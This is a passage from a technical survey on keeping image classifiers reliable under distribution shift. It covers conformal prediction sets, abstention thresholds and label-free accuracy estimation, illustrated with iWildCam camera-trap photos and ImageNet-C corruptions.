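| Contrast | 93%, 89%, 60% | 93%, 93%, 87% |

Adaptation alone, with the original threshold, raised coverage from 7% to 54% under level 5 Gaussian noise. In a stream of photos whose severity moved gradually between levels 1 and 5, scaling alone gave 84% coverage with 37 labels per set, and scaling with adaptation gave 88% with 22. The online methods that reached 90% needed at least 101 labels per set, even though they received the true label after every prediction. However, their coverage was steadier. In the worst run of 128 photos, scaling with adaptation missed the target by 20 points, compared with 7 or less for the steadiest of the online methods.

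On iWildCam, scaling by u² raised coverage from 84% to 88%, with an average of 5.5 labels per set, and adaptation added one more percentage point. Scaling by u alone had no visible effect.

The method has no coverage guarantee, and it works only if the network's entropy rises on images it is likely to get wrong. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photos chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, scaling by u² raised coverage only from 3% to 27%. A network that confidently labels a bobcat as a raccoon has low entropy, so its prediction sets stay small.

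### Recalibrating from the top probabilities

In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) use the unlabelled new photos to choose a stricter coverage target for the old ones. They look for a miss rate β such that calibrating on the old photos at 1 − β gives the intended coverage, 1 − α, on the new photos.

For a 90% target, one estimate of β comes from the photos with the lowest confidence. If 10% of the new photos have a confidence below 0.20, but only 2% of the old photos do, this estimate is 0.02. Another estimate comes from the photos with the highest confidence. If 10% of the old photos have a confidence above 0.99, but only 4% of the new ones do, this estimate is 0.04. Yilmaz and Heckel use the smaller value, so the calibration step would run on the old photos with a target of 98%. They calculate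 both because overconfident networks give very few photos a low confidence, which can make the first estimate inaccurate.

Yilmaz and Heckel's method, used with the simplest score, almost closed the coverage gap on several natural shifts of ImageNet. Without recalibration, coverage on sketches was only 38%. The competing methods predicted the threshold from summaries of the network's confidence, such as its average. Yilmaz and Heckel trained them on artificially altered photos of the kind found in ImageNet-C, a step their own method does not need.

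The paper proves that the method works for one simplified model of shift and states that no such method can work in general. The method relies on the ranking of confidences changing in step with the true labels' scores, so, like entropy scaling, it fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. One advantage over preparing for the worst case is that the prediction sets stay small when the new photos are easy.

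### Weights from optimal transport

Correia and Louizos also weight the calibration photos, but without estimating a likelihood ratio. They start from the fact that coverage depends only on the scores of the true labels. At a threshold of s, coverage on the old photos is F_P(s), the share of those photos whose true label scores at most s. Coverage on the new photos is F_Q(s), defined in the same way. The closer the two curves are, the smaller the loss of coverage.

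Without labels, nobody can draw the curve F_Q. But the network gives a score to every possible label of each new photo, and the true label's score must be among them. Taking the lowest score on every photo gives a curve F_low that never runs below F_Q, and taking the highest gives a curve F_high that never runs above it. Let Δ be the difference between promised and actual coverage, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. Then

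$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\int p(s)\,\Bigl(|F_P - F_{\text{low}}| + |F_P - F_{\text{high}}| + F_{\text{low}} - F_{\text{high}}\Bigr)\,ds$$

where p(s) is the density of the old photos' true-label scores. The difference F_low − F_high is the uncertainty left by the missing labels. The name of the method comes from a looser form of the bound, which uses the cost of moving one distribution of scores onto another.

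The algorithm adjusts the weights of the calibration photos to make the right-hand side as small as possible, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores. It uses labelled old photos and unlabelled new ones, 300 of each in the main experiments.

The lowest and highest scores are often far from the true ones, so Correia and Louizos also tried a pair of curves based on randomly drawn labels. For one curve, they drew each photo's label from the network's own probabilities, as if these were correct. For the other, they gave every label equal probability, as if the network's predictions carried no information. The true curve usually lies between the two, but this is no longer guaranteed.

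The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the mean number of labels in brackets. All rows use the same two ResNet-50s as the uncorrected results in the previous section.

| Correction | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, level 1 | ImageNet-C, level 3 | ImageNet-C, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 80.3% (25.8) | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2% (79.7) | 96.6% (42.4) | 93.7% (119.3) | 86.1% (282.0) |
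| Separate threshold for each photo | 67.7% (109.6) | 88.9% (548.5) | 85.6% (635.7) | 84.9% (754.4) |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (37.5) | 92.7% (17.8) | 89.4% (72.2) | 74.7% (151.4) |
| Optimal transport, randomly drawn labels | 88.2% (46.2) | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) |

Optimal transport with randomly drawn labels recovers most of the lost coverage, but it overshoots the target when the shift is mild. At level 1, its prediction sets have 29 labels when 11 would have been enough. The method is not reliable enough to use by default, and Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift before applying it.

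Coverage at level 5 also varied widely by corruption type. It was 96% for brightness and 93% for defocus blur, but between 62% and 66% for the three kinds of noise. The results for each type average 79.5% with 206 labels, which is lower than the level 5 average. Coverage under noise was probably low because the weighted threshold can never exceed the highest of the 300 calibration scores, and 90% coverage under heavy noise may require a higher threshold.

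The effect of sample size on iWildCam fits this explanation. With 300 unlabelled new photos, increasing the labelled old photos from 30 to 3,000 cut the average gap Δ from 10.9 points to 5.8. With 300 labelled old photos, increasing the unlabelled new ones from 30 to 3,000 cut it only from 8.3 to 7.3.

The entropy-scaling row needs caution because it differs from the original results. For level 5 Gaussian noise on a ResNet-50, Correia and Louizos report 76% coverage, while Kasa and colleagues report 38% with their stronger scaling and no adaptation. Both papers report 7% coverage without correction, so the two versions of the scaling must differ.

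Correia and Louizos repeated the tests with artificially skewed class frequencies. The optimal-transport results barely changed, at 88.2% on iWildCam and 84.5% at level 5, but coverage with entropy scaling fell to 31% at level 5. This drop is hard to explain, because heavy damage should make the network uncertain whatever the mix of classes. It may be another effect of the implementation.

The separate thresholds come from a method by Gibbs and colleagues that aims for correct coverage under every shift in a class chosen beforehand. It is unclear what that class should be for corrupted photos and new cameras. The general-purpose choice in this test gave very large prediction sets and reduced coverage on iWildCam. It was also slow, taking 1.5 seconds per photo with 300 calibration photos and 30 seconds with 1,000.

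### Preparing for the worst case

Another approach sets a limit on the shift in advance and chooses a threshold that maintains coverage for every shift within that limit. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the limit with two numbers. The global parameter ρ is the share of photos whose scores may change by any amount, and the local parameter ε is the most that any other photo's score may change. ρ can account for a few mislabelled or completely unfamiliar photos, and ε for small amounts of sensor noise.

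If Q(β) is the value that a share β of the calibration scores does not exceed, the threshold for the worst case is

$$q = Q(1-\alpha+\rho) + \varepsilon$$

with a small further correction for the size of the calibration set. For a 90% target and ρ = 0.05, one takes the 95% point of the scores instead of the 90% point, then adds ε. If ρ is 0.10 or more, the only safe set is the full list of labels, because all the photos that changed arbitrarily could be misses.

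The score is −log p, where p is the probability of the label, so adding ε divides the probability cutoff by e^ε. Suppose noise reduces the true label's probability to 40% of its clean value on every photo. Each true label's score then rises by log 2.5, or 0.92. With ε = 0.92 and ρ = 0, a probability cutoff of 0.30 falls to 0.12, which matches the result of recalibrating on the noisy photos in the previous section's example.

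Unlike likelihood-ratio weighting, this method does not need the old and new images to overlap. Aolaritei and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with random noise added to every pixel and up to 5% of the labels changed. They set ρ to the share of changed labels and ε to twice the noise limit, and coverage stayed at or above 90%. In theory, the multiplier should come from a bound on how sharply the score can change with the image, but that bound was too loose to be useful, so they chose 2 empirically.

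On iWildCam, they had no such guide. They calibrated on photos from the training cameras, then plotted coverage at new cameras for many combinations of ε and ρ. The combinations that gave 90% coverage produced prediction sets containing about 7 of the 182 labels.

This is far fewer than the 46 labels from optimal transport at 88.2% coverage, but the comparison reflects the classifiers more than the correction methods. Correia and Louizos trained their ResNet-50 from scratch, and it needed about 52 labels per photo even with a threshold set on labelled photos from the new cameras. Aolaritei and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50. Results from Kasa and colleagues support this reading, since they also used a ResNet-50 and reached 89% coverage with 5.6 labels using a completely different correction.

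Drawing the 90% curve requires the test labels, so nobody could have predicted the 7-label result before deployment either. A researcher who had those labels could simply recalibrate with them, which would give practically the same threshold as every combination on the curve.

If the kind of damage is known, an engineer could choose ε and ρ in advance by deliberately damaging labelled photos. For each value of ε, the engineer would set ρ to the share of photos on which the true label's score rises by more than ε, then keep the pair that gives the lowest threshold. The guarantee depends on how well the simulation matches the real damage, and an engineer who can simulate the damage could also calibrate directly on the damaged copies. The worst-case version is more useful when the strength of the damage will vary up to a known limit.

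A natural way to choose ε and ρ for new cameras is to look at how much the scores differed between earlier ones. One could treat a group of labelled cameras as new and find the values that would have covered most of them. But the same information also allows a more direct way to set the threshold.

### Treating each camera as one observation

The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction also works with cameras in place of photos. John Duchi and colleagues developed guarantees of this kind in 2024. For each of m labelled cameras, one finds the lowest threshold that covers at least 90% of that camera's photos, then sorts the m thresholds. The final threshold is the k-th smallest, where

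$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

If the new camera is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The chosen threshold therefore covers at least 90% of the new camera's photos with probability at least 1 − δ. The method requires camera identities and labelled photos from earlier cameras, but no data from the new one.

iWildCam's 32 out-of-distribution validation cameras would be suitable for this. For 90% certainty about a new camera, k is 30, so the threshold is the third highest of the 32. For 95% certainty it is the highest, and 99% certainty would require at least 99 cameras. The 243 training cameras cannot fill the gap, because the network has already learned their backgrounds and does better on them than it would on a new camera.

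This guarantee is stronger than 90% coverage over all photos pooled together, but the prediction sets at easy sites will be larger than necessary because the threshold has to work even for cameras that are nearly the hardest.

Drawing one random photo from each of the 32 cameras and calibrating on those photos as usual gives a weaker guarantee. The prediction set for a random photo from a new camera then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true label, averaged over cameras, but coverage at a particular camera can still be poor.

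Both guarantees depend on how the new sites are chosen, because they assume that those sites are exchangeable with the old ones. This holds for a random split of existing cameras, as in WILDS, but not when a project expands from rainforest to desert, however many rainforest cameras it has.

### Unknown mixtures of known domains

Sometimes new data contain only familiar domains, such as day and night photos, in different proportions. A separate threshold for each domain then maintains coverage whatever the mixture, as class thresholds do under label shift, provided the photos within each domain have not changed. If the photos' domains are unknown, the system can apply the highest threshold to all of them. Both methods need labelled photos from each domain, but neither needs the new proportions.

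Knowing each domain's proportion of the new data would allow smaller prediction sets. If the domain of each photo is known, the likelihood ratio is the domain's share of the new photos divided by its share of the old ones, as in the day-and-night example. Wang and Goel show that their clipped weights then reduce to this ratio, capped at B, so no complicated function has to be learned. According to Correia and Louizos, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues also applies, in practice, only when the new data are a mixture of the sources used for calibration.

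On ImageNet-C, each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity level could serve as a domain. Calibrating on all of them would protect against any mixture of them, but not against a new type of corruption. A threshold high enough for level 5 noise would also give very large prediction sets on clean photos. For a new wildlife camera, the calibration domains would have to include its background and species, so the camera-by-camera guarantee is usually a better fit.

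### Why unlabelled photos cannot guarantee coverage

No method can use unlabelled photos alone to guarantee 90% coverage under every possible shift, unless its prediction sets are nearly useless. As in the tapir example of the previous section, a method must produce the same sets in any situations that differ only in the missing labels. For a fixed collection of new photos, there are 182 such situations, one for each iWildCam label, in which that label is correct for every photo.

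If every photo shows an ocelot, a method reaches 90% coverage only if it includes "ocelot" in at least 90% of its sets. The same is true of every other label. To reach 90% coverage in all of these cases, the method's sets must therefore contain an average of at least 0.9 × 182, or about 164, of iWildCam's labels. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the minimum average is 900.

The situations in the proof are unrealistic, and a method can do much better by assuming they don't occur. Choosing a method therefore mostly means deciding which assumption to make. All the methods below also need labelled photos from the old source.

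| What can be assumed about the shift | Suitable method | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of image in new proportions, with the same right labels | Clipped likelihood-ratio weights | Unlabelled new photos |
| Only the class frequencies change | Weights from the class frequencies | Unlabelled new photos |
| Known damage up to a known strength | Worst-case threshold | A realistic simulation of the damage |
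| Unknown damage that makes the network less confident | Entropy scaling with adaptation, or optimal-transport weights | A batch of unlabelled new photos |
| New cameras resemble a random draw from the old ones | Ranking the cameras' thresholds | Camera identities, and dozens of labelled cameras kept out of training |
| Known domains in unknown proportions | Highest domain threshold | Labelled photos from every domain |

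Only benchmark results support the methods in the row for unknown damage. The methods in the other rows have guarantees if their assumptions hold and the estimates are good enough, but users can rarely check those assumptions without labels from the new source.

A small number of labels often removes the need to choose between these methods. Ordinary calibration on 100 independently drawn, labelled photos from the new source gives an average coverage of at least 90% under any shift, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. At level 5 of ImageNet-C, optimal-transport weights averaged 84% coverage, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across corruption types and repeated runs. However, collecting 100 independent photos from a new wildlife camera may take months.

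## Abstaining on doubtful images and estimating accuracy without labels

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the photo to a person. The score is usually the softmax confidence, but any number that tends to be higher for correct predictions can be used.

### Answered share and the risk-coverage curve

Two quantities describe the system at a threshold γ:

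$$\text{answered share} = P(s(X) \ge \gamma), \qquad \text{selective error} = P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid s(X) \ge \gamma)$$

where s is the confidence score. The selective error is the error rate among the answered photos. Raising the threshold lowers the answered share and, if the score is any good, the selective error too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against answered share for every threshold ("coverage" here means the answered share). The area under it (AURC) is the selective error averaged over all answered shares, so lower is better.

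*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compares three ImageNet classifiers. If selective error is limited to 2%, one vision transformer can answer 61.9% of the photos and a smaller one 36.2%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, though accurate, cannot meet the limit at any threshold because its selective error never falls below 5%. When it answers only a small share of the photos, making the threshold stricter increases the error.

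### Why ranking matters more than calibration

Suppose a classifier labels ten photos with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, and gets only the last three wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.945 and its accuracy is 70%, so it is badly overconfident. But if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.93, it labels seven photos and gets them all right. Its selective error, averaged over the most confident 10% of photos, the most confident 20% and so on up to 100%, is 6.5%, the lowest possible with three mistakes in ten.

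A second classifier also gets seven of the ten photos right, but its confidence is 0.70 every time. That confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which photos to abstain on, because any threshold accepts all ten or none.

Temperature scaling therefore does little for abstention. It can change how photos rank by confidence only when there are more than two classes, and the new ranking isn't always better. Suppose there are three classes, and photo A's top logit is 2 above the second and 20 above the third, while photo B's is 3 above both others. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. At T = 2 they become 0.73 and 0.69, so A now ranks above B.

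Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, object that just rescaling the logits could make a softmax score look better or worse. They propose using the gap between the two largest logits instead. This gap ranks B above A at every temperature.

### What shift does to a fixed threshold

The two-class model from the discussion of temperature scaling shows how a threshold set on clean images can fail. After scaling, its confidence was 0.88 on every clean image and 0.82 on every noisy one, while its accuracy was 88% on clean images and 62% on noisy ones. With a threshold of 0.80, the model classifies every image, and its selective error rises from 12% on clean images to 38% on noisy ones. With a threshold of 0.85, it classifies every clean image and abstains on every noisy one. In real data, confidence varies from photo to photo, so the share of images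 classified and the selective error usually both change.

If a classifier stayed calibrated under shift, at most 20% of the predictions it made with confidence of 0.80 or higher would be wrong, and only the number of images sent to reviewers would be unpredictable. Calibration error usually grows as the shift becomes more severe, so the 20% limit becomes less reliable under severe shift, where it is most needed.

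The answered share can be measured without labels, so it can be used to detect shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how low the share can plausibly go on familiar data and treats anything lower as a sign of shift. In the example, this method would detect the noise at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.80, where the errors occur.

A guarantee on the selective error requires assumptions about the shift. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that the right label for each image stays the same and that no kind of image becomes more than B times as common. Suppose the system answered 80% of the old photos and got 2% of those answers wrong, which is 1.6% of all the old photos. If B = 3, these assumptions imply that it answers at most 3 × 1.6% = 4.8% of the new photos wrongly. If it answers 60% of the new photos, the selective error is therefore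 at most 4.8/60 = 8%. As with likelihood-ratio weighting, heavy corruption breaks the second assumption and a new camera can break both.

### Which confidence scores held up

Liang and colleagues tested a range of scores on two pretrained networks. For ImageNet they used EVA, which is 88.8% accurate on clean photos, and added ImageNet-C photos at level 3 with all 19 corruption types to the clean ones, so about 95% of the photos were corrupted. For iWildCam they used FLYP and combined photos from the training cameras with photos from new cameras, which made up about 84% of the total. The table gives the AURC in percent.

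| Confidence score | ImageNet, clean | Clean plus ImageNet-C | iWildCam, training cameras | Training plus new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two logits | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 3.4 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Nearness to training photos | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| Largest logit | 4.6 | 7.6 | 24.7 | 27.9 |
| Energy (a smoothed largest logit) | 6.9 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 34.4 |

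The logit gap did best on ImageNet, especially when the classifier answered only a small share of the images. Averaged over shares of up to 10%, its selective error on the mixture was 0.24%, compared with 4.5% for softmax confidence. On iWildCam the two methods were about equal.

The last three scores in the table come from research on detecting images of unknown classes. They are poorly suited to abstention because a classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly. FLYP's accuracy at new cameras is probably about 76%, so abstaining on photos at random would give a selective error of about 24%, and the energy score apparently did worse than that.

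These results show how well each score could work with the right threshold. Liang and colleagues did not set a threshold on the old data and apply it to the new data, so the results don't show how much a fixed threshold's performance would change.

They also tested only one severity level. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) covers all five on CIFAR-10-C and compares each classifier with an ideal score that ranks every correct prediction above every mistake. For a classifier with accuracy a, the ideal selective error at answered share c is

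$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{a}{c}\right)$$

Real classifiers fell further behind this ideal as severity increased. Abstention got worse because the classifiers made more mistakes and because their confidence was less useful for identifying them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but did not close this gap, while ensembles improved the ranking of predictions by confidence.

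*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared many scores on tests that included iWildCam and corrupted CIFAR images at all five levels. Plain softmax confidence did best overall. The iWildCam results from Liang and colleagues fit this, but the EVA results don't, probably because some networks have unusually poor softmax confidences.

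Cattelan and Silva looked for a repair that needs no retraining, and tested candidates on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The best simple method rescales each photo's logits,

$$z'_k = \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert_p}$$

and uses the largest result as the score. Here z̄ is the mean logit, and the bottom of the fraction measures the overall size of that photo's logits, with the power p tuned on labelled photos. One photo per class was enough for the tuning. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55.3% of photos at a 2% error, and differences in abstention between the 84 networks came almost entirely from their accuracy. Cattelan and Silva report that the gains persisted under distribution shift.

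A sensible first step is to plot the risk-coverage curve for softmax confidence on labelled old photos. If the error doesn't fall steadily as the classifier answers on fewer photos, the logit gap or the rescaled logits are worth trying.

### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier's confidence can also provide an estimate of its accuracy on new photos without labelling them. The simplest estimate is the mean confidence, which is right only if the classifier is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. A slightly better estimate, called difference of confidence, subtracts the fall in mean confidence between the old photos and the new ones from the accuracy on the old photos.

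Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It starts with labelled old photos that the classifier was not trained on, and finds the threshold t for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) < t] = \text{error rate on the old photos}$$

The estimated error on the new photos is then the share of them that score below t. The score can be the softmax confidence or the negative entropy.

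Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten old photos right, and its three lowest confidences are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the number of photos below the threshold equals the number of mistakes, which is two. If 40 of 100 new photos have a confidence below 0.75, the estimated accuracy on the new photos is 60%.

The two old photos below the threshold may not be the two that the classifier got wrong. It may have been wrong at 0.60 and 0.95 and right at 0.70. ATC would then count the mistake at 0.95 as correct and the correct prediction at 0.70 as a mistake, and the two errors would cancel. The estimate for the new photos is right only if mistakes above the threshold are exactly as common among them as correct predictions below it. If a new camera adds confident mistakes, such as bobcats labelled as raccoons, ATC will overestimate the accuracy.

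The table gives each estimate's average error, in percentage points of accuracy. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of photos on which two separately trained networks disagree.

| Test photos | Mean confidence | Difference of confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 19 types at five levels | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| New ImageNet photos and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
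| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

Garg and colleagues took the measurements in the first four rows, using one type of network on many test sets. The last row comes from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which averaged over at least 150 networks and used the entropy version of ATC.

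ATC was clearly the best of the four on ImageNet-C and several natural shifts, but the worst on iWildCam. The mean confidence did well on iWildCam, possibly because temperature scaling on photos from the training cameras removed much of the overconfidence. Baek and colleagues tried these estimates with and without temperature scaling and reported the better result, which gives the estimates a small advantage they would not have in a real project.

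### When the estimate must fail

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier under every shift, for the same reason as in the tapir example for prediction sets. Estimating it is possible only if the unlabelled photos and the assumptions about the shift together determine how probable each label is for each new image.

They also prove that ATC works in a simplified setting with two features. One is a genuine feature of the class, and the other, like a familiar background, usually indicates the right class but sometimes the wrong one. The classifier relies on both, so it makes mistakes when the background is misleading. If photos with misleading backgrounds become more common but otherwise look the same, the old threshold still gives the right accuracy. If the genuine feature also becomes weaker, ATC overestimates the accuracy. A new wildlife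 camera brings new backgrounds as well as new proportions, so iWildCam is a poor match for the case where ATC works.

### Later methods

Baek and colleagues use agreement between networks in a different way. For each pair of networks, they measure the share of photos that both label the same, once on old photos and once on new ones. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, the points for all pairs often lie close to a straight line. For neural networks, accuracy on old and new photos usually follows nearly the same line:

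$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The slope a and intercept b come from agreement alone, so they require no labels for the new photos.

On CIFAR-10-C fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. It predicts about 88% accuracy in fog for a network with 95% accuracy on clean photos, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87%. On iWildCam, the agreement line predicts 57% accuracy at new cameras for a network with 75% at the old ones, while the accuracy line gives 67%. The agreement points in this case lie far from any line (R² of 0.42), which is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. A refined version of the method that also uses each network's own agreement with the others had an average error of 5.0 percentage points on iWildCam.

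Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, replace ATC's single threshold with a learned map of where correct and incorrect predictions lie among the logits. They argue that one threshold can mislead when classes that were rare in training become common. On Amazon reviews with a changed mix of groups, their accuracy estimates were off by about 1 point on average, compared with 5.8 to 5.9 for ATC. ATC did better on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.2 for their method.

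Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 measures and favour one that is high when predictions are confident and also spread over many classes. If P is the table of probabilities for n photos and K classes, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}}$$

where the top is the sum of the table's singular values. Deng and colleagues warn that such measures may struggle when classes are very unequal. A single wildlife camera is an extreme case. With iWildCam's 182 classes, a perfect and fully confident classifier would score only 0.15 at a camera with four equally common species, compared with 1 if all classes were equally common.

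Accuracy over all photos is also a poor measure of accuracy on rare species. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which works with medical images, estimates performance for each class by fitting separate parameters to each. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses simultaneous changes in population and data quality, as when a camera moves to a new forest and its lens gets dirty.

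### A camera-trap project

In an invented example, a project sets its threshold using photos from old cameras, where the classifier answers 85% of photos with a selective error of 2%. The project therefore plans to review 15,000 of 100,000 photos from new cameras.

| True class | Photos | Sent to reviewers | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60,000 | 12,000 | 47,500 | 500 |
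| Deer | 38,000 | 12,000 | 25,500 | 500 |
| Ocelot | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 25,000 | 73,100 | 1,900 |

The reviewers get 10,000 more photos than planned, which adds 20 hours of work at 500 photos an hour. The selective error is 2.5%, close to the target, but 900 of the 2,000 ocelot photos get the wrong label without anyone looking at them. The project's records therefore miss 45% of the ocelot photos even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

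A confidence threshold is least effective for species that the classifier confidently mistakes for something more familiar. In the 2018 experiment on new locations, for example, a threshold of 0.80 would probably have accepted both mislabelled bobcats.

In a real example from the United Kingdom, *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) chose thresholds for an animal detector and a species classifier on 4,626 validation images, then applied them unchanged to photos from other sources. Accuracy was almost the same as with the default settings (88.9% versus 88.8%). But macro recall, the share of each species' photos that the system labels correctly, averaged over species, was 0.813 instead of 0.866. The new thresholds improved the results for empty frames and cats but worsened them for other species.

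A detector's confidence threshold can be riskier than a threshold that sends doubtful photos to reviewers, because photos below the detector's threshold may be treated as empty. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an Idaho project that avoided manual review of an estimated 80% of its images by discarding those without a confident detection. Most of the project's images were empty, so most of the skipped review was unnecessary, but any images of animals the detector missed were discarded too.

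Sending more photos to reviewers can help when confidence still separates right from wrong predictions, as in the hardest region of *SatoyamaCT*, but it can also add a lot of work. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a North Carolina project in which 56% of 2.2 million wildlife images showed white-tailed deer. A stricter threshold for "deer" might catch more misidentified animals, but it would also send reviewers many photos of actual deer.

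Checking a random sample of the answered photos takes less work. If all 900 misidentified ocelots in the example were labelled "deer", a random 200 of the "deer" answers would include about seven of them. The sample should include photos from every new camera, but not several from the same burst. Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), experts re-examined photos where a confident prediction contradicted the human label, and most of the predictions were right.

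Labels are also the more reliable way to estimate accuracy at new cameras. If the true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 100 independently drawn and correctly labelled photos will be off by about 3.5 points on average. That is a smaller error than any of the label-free estimates from Baek and colleagues had on iWildCam. On ImageNet-C, ATC's average error was 2.5 points, and matching that would take about 250 labelled images if the true accuracy were near 50%. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for familiar kinds of image damage, or for deciding which new cameras to label first.

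## How well benchmark results carry over to deployed classifiers

A team choosing a classifier to use in a new forest rarely has labelled photos from it, but can usually find published scores on ImageNet-C or similar tests. Those scores help the team choose only if classifiers that perform well on artificially corrupted images also perform well when the setting really changes.

### From artificial damage to natural shift

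Accurate classifiers tend to do well on every test set, so almost any two tests will look related. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

where β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They compared 204 ImageNet models. Among those with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the set of newly gathered photos. No single corruption type predicted robustness to natural shifts consistently. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and in the best case this cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier.

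Plain accuracy on familiar data is often a better guide. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's score on shifted data against its score on familiar data. When the scores were transformed in the way Baek and colleagues later transformed agreement between networks, the points often lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

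| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
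| Tissue slides | Slides from a new hospital | 0.40 |

On iWildCam, pretrained networks with a higher macro F1 at the old cameras usually also scored higher at the new ones, but the scatter is wide enough that two similar networks can rank in the opposite order at the new cameras. This pattern is not reliable on every dataset. On the tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate on slides from the new one.

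How the data are split also matters. An earlier version of iWildCam randomly assigned photos from the training cameras to the training and ID test sets, so photos from one burst could be in both. With that split, Miller and colleagues found that nearly all the pretrained networks had high ID scores, but their scores at new cameras varied widely.

They also offer a simple model of why the lines appear. Suppose there are two classes, each a cloud of points with the same spread in every direction, and a shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the spread by γ. For a linear classifier,

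$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 88% and one with 80% drops to 72%, so their order stays the same. This no longer holds if the spread grows by different factors in different directions. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation to all of them, so classifiers that rely on the directions with less variation lose more accuracy. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They also found that many corruption types follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

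Accuracy on ImageNet itself only weakly predicts accuracy on wildlife photos. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 architectures on the camera-trap photos from the 2018 study and tested them on photos from locations seen in training. Among networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.17, and each additional percentage point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about 0.1 points on the wildlife photos.

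### Which corruptions are informative

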